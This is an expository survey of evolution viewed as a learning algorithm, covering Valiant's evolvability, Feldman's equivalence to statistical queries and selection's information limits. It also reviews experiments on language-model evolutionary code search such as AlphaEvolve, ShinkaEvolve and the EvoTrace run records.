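The computer scientist Leslie Valiant supplied such a definition. He had earlier introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory of what a learner can work out from examples in a realistic amount of time. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks the corresponding question about evolution. Darwin's theory explains that complicated mechanisms can arise through small improvements, but it doesn't specify which ones realistic populations can evolve and which are too complex.

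In his model, an organism faces situations made up of n conditions, each of which is on or off. An ideal rule f gives the best response to every situation, also on or off, and the organism has its own rule r. Each experience earns +1 if r agrees with f and −1 if it doesn't. The performance of r is the average over all situations x, weighted by how often they occur:

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is the probability of situation x, and "on" and "off" count as +1 and −1. A perfect rule has a performance of 1, and a coin flip averages 0.

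Each generation begins with a limited set of variants of r, each tested on a sample of experiences. If any variants beat r by more than a small tolerance, one of them becomes the next r. Otherwise, the next r is a variant that performs about as well as r, and may be r itself. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this procedure reliably gets close to any rule in the class, from any starting point, using resources that grow only polynomially with n. With 50 conditions, a polynomial such as n² is 2,500, while the exponential 2^n is more than a thousand trillion.

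The important restriction in Valiant's model is that evolution can use only each variant's total performance, not the individual experiences behind it. Valiant justifies this by pointing out that the relation between genes and behaviour may be extremely complicated, and that evolution works without any understanding of it. A PAC learner, by contrast, can use each example to adjust its hypothesis in any way it can compute efficiently.

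Some rules are still evolvable. A monotone conjunction is on exactly when every condition in some hidden set is on. Suppose the set is conditions 1, 2 and 3, each condition is on half the time, independently of the others, and evolution starts with a rule that is always on. That rule is wrong in 7/8 of situations. Adding each condition in turn reduces the errors measurably, first to 3/8, then to 1/8, then to zero.

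Evolution may add the irrelevant condition 4 to the initial rule, because this also cuts the errors, from 7/8 to 1/2, by making the rule fire less often. Once the three relevant conditions are present, dropping condition 4 is an improvement. Valiant proves that adding, removing and swapping conditions in this way succeeds for every monotone conjunction when all situations are equally likely. The number of generations is modest, roughly proportional to n log(n/ε), where ε is the permitted error. However, his proof uses on the order of (n/ε)^6 experiences to test each variant, which is 64 trillion for 20 conditions and an error of 0.1. Smaller samples may be enough in practice, but "evolvable" is a theoretical standard and doesn't guarantee a fast search.

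Parity functions are not evolvable. An example is a lamp connected to some of 20 switches, where flipping any connected switch turns it on or off. The task is to find out which switches are connected. If ten are, a guess that includes only nine of the ten predicts the lamp correctly in exactly half of all situations, and so does a guess that includes none of them. Selection therefore cannot favor guesses that are closer to the truth. Valiant relies on a theorem by Michael Kearns to show that representing the guesses differently does not help. To find the connected switches among n, either the population or the number of generations must grow exponentially with n.

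A learner that sees individual examples can solve the same problem easily. Each record of switch positions and lamp state gives one equation about the connections, and slightly more than 20 random records are usually enough to work out which of the 20 switches are connected. So parities are learnable but not evolvable, and evolvability is strictly weaker than PAC learning.

Vitaly Feldman then showed that it matches learning from correlational statistical queries, in which a learner chooses a function and receives an estimate of how strongly that function correlates with the target. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) sets out his 2008 result as two theorems. Together, they establish that an evolutionary algorithm can evolve a class of functions if and only if an algorithm can learn that class from such queries.

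The second theorem is easier to understand. A variant's performance in Valiant's model is its correlation with the ideal rule, so testing a variant is a query of this kind. The first theorem is more surprising, because it shows that any learning algorithm of this type can be turned into an evolutionary one. This is possible because a mutation in Valiant's model can be any randomized computation that runs in polynomial time, so mutations can carry out much of the computation that a learning algorithm would.

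Feldman's *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) notes that several variants of Valiant's model are equivalent to the original. The type of feedback can still make a difference. Valiant had asked whether any significant class of functions could evolve regardless of how often each situation occurs. Feldman showed that conjunctions can if the score reflects the squared size of each error, whereas the original model only counts answers as right or wrong. This gives the designer of an evaluator a theoretical reason to use graded scores.

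These theorems give far better support than the shared formulas do for the claim that natural selection is a learning algorithm, because the definition excludes some cases. They also show that natural selection is a restricted learner. The theorems apply to single fixed targets, but Valiant suggests that evolution escapes some of the restriction by working in stages. A set of simple rules evolves first because each is useful in itself, and their outputs then become inputs for the next set. He calls this "evolvable target pursuit" and argues that it can build mechanisms of any complexity, provided every set is beneficial when it appears. This resembles carry-over between tasks, although it depends on the environment presenting suitable tasks in a suitable order.

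### Evolution against a faster learner

Valiant's theory distinguishes what evolution can achieve from what it can't, but it explains little about how efficient ordinary selection is. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) measures that efficiency in a very simple case, a population of fixed size with two types, A and B, one of which reproduces faster. It compares how quickly several procedures can establish which type reproduces faster.

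The researchers model evolution with the Moran process, a standard model in population genetics. At each step, one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to be chosen, and its offspring replaces another individual picked at random. They treat the proportion of A in the population as the confidence that A is fitter, and count a majority of A as a decision that A is fitter. In the main simulations, A is twice as fit as B, and the population has 1,000 members, half of them A at the start.

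The competing procedure uses Bayes' rule to calculate which mixture of A and B would make the next birth and death most informative. It sets the population to that mixture, runs one Moran step, updates the probability that A is fitter, and repeats. Over 12,000 trials, its average confidence levelled off after about 100 steps, whereas the Moran process needed about 10,000. The Moran process still made fewer wrong decisions than a Bayesian procedure that chose the mixtures at random, and its confidence varied much less from trial to trial than that of the best method. Miller-Dickson and colleagues speculate that slow, steady change may protect a population from settling too soon on the wrong type.

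The hundredfold gap comes from a comparison that gave the Bayesian procedure advantages no natural population has. It could reset the mixture at any time, and it was given in advance the fact that one type was exactly twice as fit as the other. A Moran step is also only a single birth, so 10,000 steps in a population of 1,000 amount to ten births per member. The researchers note that selection isn't designed to extract information. It increases the fitter type as it goes, which benefits the population but moves it away from the most informative mixtures. Because the experiment had two types and no mutation, it tested only how well selection reweights existing variants, not how evolution finds new ones.

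### A limit on information per round

How much could selection achieve in one round under ideal conditions? Frank measures the gain by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory that compares the frequencies after selection, q′, with those before, q:

D(q′‖q) = Σ q_i′ log₂(q_i′ / q_i)

The information gain from selection is the average, over the new population, of the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which each variant's share has changed. If selection removes half of a set of equally common variants, each survivor's share doubles and the gain is one bit. In the example with three variants, the gain is only 0.23 bits, because all of them survive and their shares change moderately.

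The same measure applies to independent sampling, which keeps the best of N candidates. Give each candidate a rank u between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of everything the proposer tends to produce. Before selection, all ranks are equally likely. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its rank is N u^(N−1). The divergence between the two distributions is

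∫ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For the best of N candidates, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the result is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. For N = 100, the result is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. This figure is a maximum, because ties for first place reduce it. If every candidate fails an all-or-nothing test, the system has to choose at random and gains nothing.

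Larger rounds add little information. Selecting the best of 1,000 candidates gives at most 8.5 bits, and selecting the best of a million gives at most 18.5. With heredity, each round can start from the previous round's winner, so the limits add up. The following table shows how the total depends on how a system divides 100 evaluations into rounds, assuming that every round draws new candidates from the previous winner and keeps only the best.

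| Use of 100 evaluations | Limit per round (bits) | Limit in total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 rounds of 10 | 2.0 | 20.2 |
| 20 rounds of 5 | 1.2 | 23.4 |
| 50 rounds of 2 | 0.3 | 13.9 |

Selection must supply about k bits to make an outcome nearly certain when it would otherwise occur once in 2^k attempts. One round of selection among 100 candidates can therefore do this for an outcome with a chance of about one in 37. Ten rounds of ten candidates could in principle do it for an outcome with a chance of about one in a million, which is the advantage evolution has over independent sampling.

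Real searches may fall well short of these limits. A search can reach them only if every step towards the goal shows up in the score, and on a parity problem it would leave nearly all of the potential gain unused. Edits can also destroy what selection has gained. Frank notes that a biological population stops improving when the information it gains from selection equals what it loses to other forces such as mutation.

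A system can also exceed the figures in the table by keeping the parent in the competition, so that a round of worse children doesn't set it back. Choosing one of M options can raise the probability of any outcome at most M-fold, a gain of log₂ M bits. Comparing a single child with its parent can therefore yield up to one bit per evaluation. The search for a hidden 20-bit string took about 59 evaluations, which is within that limit. AlphaEvolve chooses parents from an archive and doesn't work in separate rounds, so the table is only a rough guide to it.

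These bits measure how far selection has shifted the candidates, and their value depends on the evaluator. A flawed evaluator can supply 20 bits about how to exploit its flaws as quickly as a sound one supplies 20 bits about the problem. Frank makes a related distinction between the amount of information and its meaning.

### Where language-model loops fit

The programs in systems such as AlphaEvolve fit this theory, but the model that edits them isn't part of the evolving population. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) applies evolutionary results to language models themselves only under explicit assumptions of heredity, variation and selection among lineages of models. A loop built on one frozen model doesn't meet those assumptions. Dalla Riva also finds that in-context learning doesn't enlarge a model's ability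 to tell situations apart, so the frozen model's ability stays as training left it.

The clearest departure from the theory is that the model's variations are informed, whereas Donald Campbell's are blind to what will work. His account of shortcuts can allow for this, because the model's knowledge came from an earlier learning process, training, and the loop still needs trials to find out which suggestions succeed. Valiant's definition also allows for it, because a mutation can be any random computation of limited length, however clever, and one call to a frozen model is such a computation. In the Price equation, the model's knowledge tends to raise the transmission term, and in the speed-limit calculation it makes good outcomes more common before selection starts. A solution that random edits would produce once in a trillion attempts might need 40 bits of selection, but only about 7 if the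 model produces it once in a hundred.

This makes it harder to attribute the results to selection. Nearly all of a loop's success might come from the model's training and very little from the archive, and none of the equations shows how much each contributed in a particular system.

A second departure is that edits depend on the archive. In the simplest models of evolution, a mutation alters one parent regardless of the rest of the population. AlphaEvolve's prompt also includes other programs, so its model can combine ideas from several of them or avoid repeating a failure. Frank's broad interpretation of the Price equation allows a descendant to have several ancestors that share the credit, although applying it here would require deciding how much credit a program gets for being in the prompt. Valiant shows that a whole population can count as a single long genome, in which one member determines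 behaviour and the others form a reserve for future mutations. He also describes a construction in which a genome stores an earlier version of itself and can produce variants that the current version alone might not. An archive serves the same purpose, so storing past candidates doesn't by itself put a loop outside his model.

Richer feedback makes the loop more like a PAC learner than like natural selection, since the loop can then use the details of particular cases. Suppose an evaluator tests each program on fresh random settings of the 20 switches and reports only the approximate percentage of correct predictions. Valiant's result then applies in full as the number of switches grows, and an excellent language model would have no advantage over random mutation. If the evaluator also returns a few dozen of the settings with the lamp's state for each, the model can write a program that solves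 the equations, and a single test will confirm the answer. The written diagnoses that AlphaEvolve's commercial version accepts can also carry far more information than the choice of a winner.

The third departure is that the frequency formula describes populations so large that luck averages out, while a run of AlphaEvolve may produce only a hundred programs. In small populations, chance can eliminate even excellent variants. In the Moran process of Miller-Dickson and colleagues, the number of individuals of type A is always r times as likely to rise as to fall at the next change, where r is A's relative fitness. So a single A with twice the fitness of everyone else still dies out half the time in a large population, and one with a 20% advantage dies out five times in six. An archive that always keeps its best program can't lose it this way, although the selection rule may take a long time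 to pick it as a parent.

Another reason Valiant needs large populations is that his organisms detect small differences in performance only by averaging over many experiences. An evaluator that checks a mathematical construction gives the exact score after one test, so a search loop can detect improvements that a natural population of the same size would miss. This advantage disappears when scores are noisy, as they are when the evaluator measures running time or uses a small sample of tasks. A program can then enter the archive as the best so far because of a lucky score, and remain a parent for later rounds unless the system retests it.

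## Controlled experiments that remove the archive or the selection

An experiment can estimate roughly how much of a search loop's results come from the model's training and how much from the archive, which the theory of selection can't do. The experimenter runs the full loop, then runs it again on the same budget with the archive disconnected, so that each program is sampled independently. If the second run finds equally good programs, the loop has added nothing to what the model gained from training, and it fails the test of benefit.

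Disconnecting the archive also removes selection, because the system has no earlier programs to choose from. To separate the two, experimenters need a third version, in which the model still sees earlier programs but these are chosen without using their scores. If this version beats independent sampling, the gain comes from having a record. If the full loop does better still, the extra gain may come from choosing parents by score. All three versions use the evaluator at the end to pick the best program, so these comparisons don't measure the evaluator's value.

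### The developers' own ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A version they call "No evolution", which gives the model the same initial program in every prompt, did worse than the full system on both tasks. A version whose prompts lacked background information about the problem also did worse on both, so the archive was one of several contributors to the full system's performance.

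Novikov and colleagues averaged three runs for each version and plotted the results against the share of the computing budget used, but did not state final scores in the text. This makes the size of the effect hard to compare with other studies. The matrix task may also suit an archive unusually well, since the changes in their printed example took 15 successive edits and affected several parts of the program.

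Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system of the same kind from the company Sakana AI. Its rule for choosing a parent multiplies two numbers:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(F − F_median))) × 1 / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, F_median is the median score on its island, λ sets how strongly scores affect the weight, and N is the number of children the program already has. A program with the median score and no children has a weight of 0.5. A much better program, with a first factor of 0.88, has a weight of 0.22 once it has three children. The search therefore keeps returning to programs it has hardly explored.

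Lange and colleagues compared this weighted rule with two others on circle packing, where the task is to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Hill climbing, which always picks the best program as the parent, improved quickly and then stalled. The other alternative was a best-of-N version that ignores history and always starts from the initial program. The weighted rule did best. Lange and colleagues report the same ranking "across all tasks", but they plot it only for circle packing.

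The ShinkaEvolve paper also concludes that choosing parents by score is important, because "random search" came last. It doesn't define that term separately, but the term seems to mean the best-of-N version. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because best-of-N lacks both an archive and selection, and either gap could explain its poor result. ShinkaEvolve can pick parents from the archive at random, and a clearly labelled test of that setting would have isolated the effect of the scores. The hill-climbing result does suggest that a search can follow the scores too closely.

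Another ShinkaEvolve experiment tests a use of the archive that needs no scores and isn't possible with independent sampling. Before running a new program, the system compares it with the stored ones and can reject it if the similarity exceeds 0.95. This improved results substantially because the system stopped evaluating near-duplicates.

### Nine problems at $20 each

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two much simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling repeatedly prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro for a complete program and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling works in generations of 20 programs. From the second generation on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation, along with their results. After ten generations, the search restarts without any earlier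 programs.

Sequential sampling thus keeps a record of earlier programs without choosing among them by score, which makes it the third version described above. Some selection remains, however. Dropping programs that crash is a mild form of it, and because the prompt shows the results, the model can build on the best of the three programs and ignore the others.

Gideoni and colleagues took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 of model use per problem. All the methods used the same prompt, which contained very little mathematical advice. The table also gives AlphaEvolve's results for reference, although its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

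| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
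| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential sampling got the same result on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve did better than independent sampling on five and worse on two, and it did better than sequential sampling on three and worse on four.

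This is a poor result for a system with tens of settings of its own, compared with three for sequential sampling. It is weaker evidence that an archive is useless, because ShinkaEvolve also sends some of its requests to cheaper Gemini models and often edits part of a program instead of writing a new one. Either choice could have cancelled out a gain from its archive. The two simple methods make a cleaner comparison, since they use the same model and the same basic prompt and differ mainly in whether the model receives earlier programs. Sequential sampling did better on four problems, independent sampling did better on two, and they tied on three. This slight advantage for keeping a record could easily be due to chance.

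Chance could have affected the result, because the table contains only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Running all three methods cost over $70 a problem, so repeating everything would have been expensive. Gideoni and colleagues repeated ShinkaEvolve on circle packing, and with the plain prompt only one of three runs reached the packing that Lange and colleagues had reported. Neglect of ShinkaEvolve is a less likely explanation. The researchers adjusted its settings because the default ones were not competitive, and Lange helped with the runs. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the research during an internship there.

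With ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing, all three runs reached that packing. The prompt states the best known result and gives advice, such as placing larger circles near the centre and paying attention to the optimisation routine. The same advice lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the advice after seeing which mistakes ShinkaEvolve tended to make. If they are right, some of what looks like efficient learning within a run is what the developers learned from earlier runs.

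### When every method reaches the same limit

The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The task is to lower an upper bound on a constant. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by building the function from a few standard polynomials and adjusting their coefficients. AlphaEvolve used the same formulation, with three coefficients to find, and reached 0.3521. All the other methods reached the same value.

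Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation themselves, rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowing terms up to the eighth instead of the fourth. With another $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as searching within the old one had. To make the circle-packing problem harder, they also limited the circles to a radius of 0.1, and all three methods stopped at 2.514.

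They conclude that the search space matters far more than the search method. The uncertainty inequality is a bad test of learning because a competent model can write a program that finds three numbers without having seen any earlier attempts. All methods therefore reach the limit, and an archive can't improve the result. A person, not the loop, also decided which functions the search could consider, and storing more programs would not have changed that decision during the run.

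### Agent scaffolds and noisy scores

An agent scaffold is a program that makes several calls to a language model and combines the answers. One call might solve a problem while another checks the solution. Lange and colleagues had used ShinkaEvolve to design scaffolds for AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions. They reported that the resulting scaffold beat hand-designed methods such as majority voting, which runs the same question through the model several times and returns the most common answer.

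Gideoni and colleagues tested that scaffold alongside one from ADAS, another system that searches for scaffolds, and the best of 50 that Gemini had written independently. All of them answered questions with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. During the search, each scaffold attempted the 2024 competition three times. On the 2025 competition, the accuracy of every searched scaffold fell by more than 10%. Majority voting's accuracy fell by about 5%, perhaps because the newer questions were harder, and it beat all the searched scaffolds. Over ten repeats of the tests, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the best of Gemini's 50 on a given run, so the two were about equally good.

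The searches had picked scaffolds that were partly lucky. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 attempts per question to bring the standard deviation of the accuracy down to half a percentage point. Since random error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, three attempts would leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The best score among 50 equally good scaffolds would then be about 5 points too high on average. In a loop with an archive, a lucky scaffold can also become an example for later ones.

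A better evaluator did help. Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising independently sampled scaffolds more times and chose the one most likely to beat all the others in a single run. This scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Independent sampling had produced a good scaffold, but the original scoring had failed to identify it.

### Programming contests and machine learning competitions

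On ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten programming problems, each method could generate only 50 programs per problem. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve lost efficiency by making partial edits, or that building each program on earlier ones led it to pursue unpromising approaches. If the second explanation is right, the archive did harm, because committing early to the wrong approach leaves few attempts to try another.

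The results were different for ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a dataset. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. The rival system was AIDE, a search program designed for Kaggle that selects programs by score and stores all its past ones. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two competitions, while sequential sampling did so in six. Sequential sampling also beat independent sampling in seven of the ten, and would have won a medal in five, compared with three for independent sampling.

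The Kaggle experiment is the study's best evidence that a record of earlier programs helps. A Kaggle program has to handle many details of the data that the competition's description may leave out, so the first attempt almost never runs. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to let both simple methods see error messages and repair each program until it worked. This gave even "independent" sampling a short memory within each attempt, but it still did worse than sequential sampling, which also passed working programs on to the next generation. Sequential sampling roughly equalled AIDE without choosing parents by score, so the experiment provides no evidence that choosing them that way helped.

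### Replacing the language model

An experimenter can also keep the loop and change the proposer. Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) did this at IBM in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, as part of a search for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code spreads k qubits of information over a larger number n of physical qubits so that the information survives some errors. A code with distance d can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, so a code with distance 12 corrects five errors and one with distance 2 corrects none.

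The system evolves programs that generate codes. Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared the language model with a traditional genetic algorithm, which made mechanical changes to the same kind of program, such as altering a number or copying a block of code. They scored each search by adding up the largest k it found at each of eight grid sizes. The genetic algorithm averaged 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the best language-model searches reached 704, one of them after 213,000 evaluations.

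However, the genetic algorithm's winning codes all had a distance of at most 2, so they couldn't correct even one error. Only the genetic algorithm was optimising for the total, which didn't account for distance, and it received no feedback on distance. The language model's search received that feedback, though the estimates were sometimes as much as 12 times too high, and it found codes with a distance of 12. The two searches also had unequal budgets, so it's unclear what the genetic algorithm would have found with distance in its score and as many evaluations as the language model had.

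The same study includes a better test of the loop. Cruz-Benito and colleagues compared random sampling with a simpler genetic algorithm that changed the codes directly, giving each 80,000 evaluations. Random sampling reached a total of 299, and the genetic algorithm reached 703, though its results varied widely between runs. Increasing the random search from 8,000 to 80,000 evaluations had raised its total only from 172 to 299. Neither method had any built-in knowledge of quantum codes, so the difference between them came from keeping good candidates and building on them. Most of the codes again had low distance.

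The loop more than doubled the result when the proposer had no knowledge, but it made little difference with Gemini on the nine mathematical problems. The tasks and measures differed, but this contrast is what one would expect if Gemini had already learned much of what it needed during training. When a model often writes a nearly optimal program at the first attempt, an archive has less room to improve the result.

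The IBM study also provides some evidence on whether the design of the search matters more than the strength of the model. One search used only Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, with a population of 100 programs, and reached 704. A second used three stronger models with the same population size and reached 464. With a population of 1,000, the same three models also reached 704. That improvement can't be credited to the larger population alone, because the search also ran for twice as many rounds and each figure comes from a single run. Novikov and colleagues found a clearer effect of the model in AlphaEvolve, where using only a small model gave worse results on the matrix task.

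### Counting model calls

A fair comparison depends on what the experimenter holds equal. Sequential sampling uses longer prompts than independent sampling, so it produces fewer programs for the same money. It must also finish one generation before starting the next. When Gideoni and colleagues held the number of evaluated programs equal instead of the dollars spent, the simple methods' results fell only slightly.

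*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team of agents learns better than one agent when both use the same frozen model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. The single agent chose actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The team added a planner that suggested goals and a critic that commented when the agent got stuck. In both cases, a search rewrote the agents' instructions based on their attempts and kept a new version only if it did at least as well on a separate set of tasks. The search used the same number of model calls in each case.

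On 134 new tasks, the single agent succeeded 88 times without evolved instructions and 101 times with them. With the instructions, it solved 20 tasks it had failed without them and failed 7 it had solved, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The evolved instructions contained practical rules, such as opening a closed container before taking something out of it. The team succeeded 103 times, which is not significantly different from the single agent's 101, and needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. Dylan and colleagues found that the search had left the planner's and critic's instructions empty. Even with two to three times as much computation during the search, the team only tied with the single agent.

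The single agent's gain is evidence of both benefit and carry-over, because the stored text improved an unchanged model's behaviour on tasks that the search had not used. It doesn't show how much the evolutionary procedure mattered, because the comparison was with an agent that had no extra instructions. A model that wrote the same number of instructions independently and kept the best might have done as well. There was also almost no gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the average score was 0.242 before evolution and 0.245 after.

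### Short runs

An archive should matter most in long runs, where gains from many rounds of selection can add up, but these experiments were mostly short. Independent sampling might keep up for the first few hundred programs and then fall behind. Sequential sampling restarted after at most ten generations, and the ALE-Bench runs ended after 50 programs, whereas AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands.

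On the kissing number problem, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, while the three $20 searches found at most 438. For many of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each new search program the best construction so far as a starting point, so it accumulated solutions as well as code. Sequential sampling passed on only programs and their scores. This difference may explain part of the gap, but AlphaEvolve probably also had a larger budget and more advice from mathematicians.

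Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at much larger budgets. They note that $20 is more than Lange and colleagues spent on circle packing, and they cite a 2026 paper by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple search rivalled AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical statements, at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But a simple search may still reuse its earlier attempts, so that result counts against elaborate designs more than against archives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took independent sampling further, drawing 25,600 samples as a baseline for their work on weight updates.

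The best score at the end of a run is also an indirect measure of benefit, because it can depend on one lucky program. A more direct experiment would stop a long run at several points and, with the same model and number of calls each time, generate a few hundred new programs from the archive at that point. It would then compare their average scores and the share that beat a fixed target. If later archives led to better programs, the system would pass the test of benefit, regardless of which method found the single best program.

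## Recorded runs and results in production

A complete record of a run links each program to its parent and to the prompt that produced it, so it reveals more about how the search reached its best score than the score alone does. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of such records for 121 runs. It covers four systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical, such as packing circles, and the other ten are the programming-contest problems of ALE-Bench LITE. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs from 18,400 model calls.

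### Classifying edits and replaying runs

Pelleriti and colleagues compared each program with its parent and had a language model label the difference with one or more of nine types of edit. The types were changing numerical settings, refining a routine, replacing a core algorithm, adding a component, removing a component, fixing a bug, making the code more efficient, tidying it without changing what it does, and adding or dropping an outside library. To check the labels, the first author classified 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of them.

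The team also wrote EvoReplay, software that reconstructs a chosen moment in a finished run. EvoTrace stores the exact prompts and programs, along with the means to score them, so an experimenter can resend an old prompt to the model, or alter a program from the middle of a run and see how the score changes.

Changes to numerical settings were the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core algorithm, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 3.58 times for changes of library. The library figure is the least certain because it rests on 104 edits and on the one label that the model did not apply reliably. Numerical changes were also useful, since they made up a larger share of the edits that set a new best score than of all edits.

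An edit that adds a new library draws mostly on what the model learned in training. An archive should help most when the model adjusts a number, since it contains the values already tried and their scores.

### Deleted lines that return

In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added restored code that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations after the deletion. One run worked on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. A program in that run had a cooling rate of 0.99992, and its child changed this to 0.99988. The search had restored 0.99992 by five iterations after the starting program, then deleted it again and restored it a second time by the fourteenth iteration.

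The archive still held the earlier programs and their scores, so this apparent forgetting more likely came from the prompt, which contains only a few earlier programs and no list of what the parent's ancestors had discarded. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model that list, but did not test this.

The 30% figure includes lines that match a deleted line except for their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing, according to an appendix, although the main text describes the restored lines as exact copies. The share rose over the course of 118 of the 121 runs. Some of that rise would occur even if the search grew no more repetitive, because the stock of deleted lines only grows and each new line has more old ones to match. Restoring a line can also be a use of memory, if the model copied it from a better program in the prompt. The records show that the loops repeat themselves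 a great deal, but not how much of the repetition is harmful.

### Short chains and dead branches

A chain of parents links each run's best program to the program the run started from. The median chain had six steps in mathematics and four in the programming contests. Each run had about 100 programs, so well over 90% of them were not ancestors of the best one. The median run found its best program about three quarters of the way through in mathematics and halfway through in the contests.

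A chain of six steps does show that the archive was in use, since a system that always started from the user's program would produce chains of one step. It doesn't show that the scores guided the search. Suppose a system picked each parent at random from all the programs so far. The expected length of the chain leading to the program made at iteration k would then be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is 4.9 for k = 75 and 4.5 for k = 49. The recorded medians of six and four are close to these values. The four systems choose parents by different rules, so this is only a rough comparison, but it means that a chain of this length could arise without any selection by score.

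The dead branches are only limited evidence of failure. The search for a hidden 20-bit string clearly learns in the sense of retention and benefit, yet it needs about 59 evaluations to make ten improvements, so about five in six attempts produce no improvement. A program without descendants may also have helped as an example in a prompt, which a chain of parents doesn't record.

### Repeating a breakthrough

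Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 notable programs, most of which had set a new best score, and sent each one's saved prompt to a model ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. At the median, they reached 76% of the original's score. The researchers conclude that the gain is "broadly reproducible" from the same context, even though the particular program is not.

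That conclusion is too generous, because the 76% is a share of the new program's whole score, not of its improvement over its parent. If the parent had scored 90 and the new program 100, a replay that scored 76 would be worse than the parent. The replays of one circle-packing prompt matched the original score, but those for an autocorrelation problem reached 96% largely by going back to the parent.

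Many breakthroughs were therefore probably lucky samples, which is evidence that the archive helps. Even if the model can't reliably write the better program again, the system has stored the first copy and can build on it. To measure the archive's contribution properly, an experimenter would also have to replay each task with a prompt from the start of the run and compare the two sets of scores.

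### Tuning the constants afterwards

Pelleriti and colleagues next took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their constants. A language model picked out the adjustable numbers, with a median of six per program, and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, then tried 24 settings. It chose the first eight at random and each of the other 16 using a statistical model fitted to all the results so far.

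Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of them with the best score from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it. The most extreme case was the Heilbronn problem, where the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program from the middle of that run reached 0.886. Tuning with two dozen evaluations that took little compute could therefore have achieved much of what the later iterations did in mathematics.

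Bayesian optimisation also learns from a record, so this result is not evidence against such learning. The procedure's rules never change, but it keeps every setting and score and uses all of them to choose the next trial. It can therefore avoid retesting a cooling rate that has already scored poorly. The language-model loops had the same kind of information on disk but used it less effectively. They did contribute the structure of the program, which tuning can't supply. It is unclear how much that structure helped, because the experiment tuned programs from the middle of runs rather than the starting programs.

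### Public and private scores

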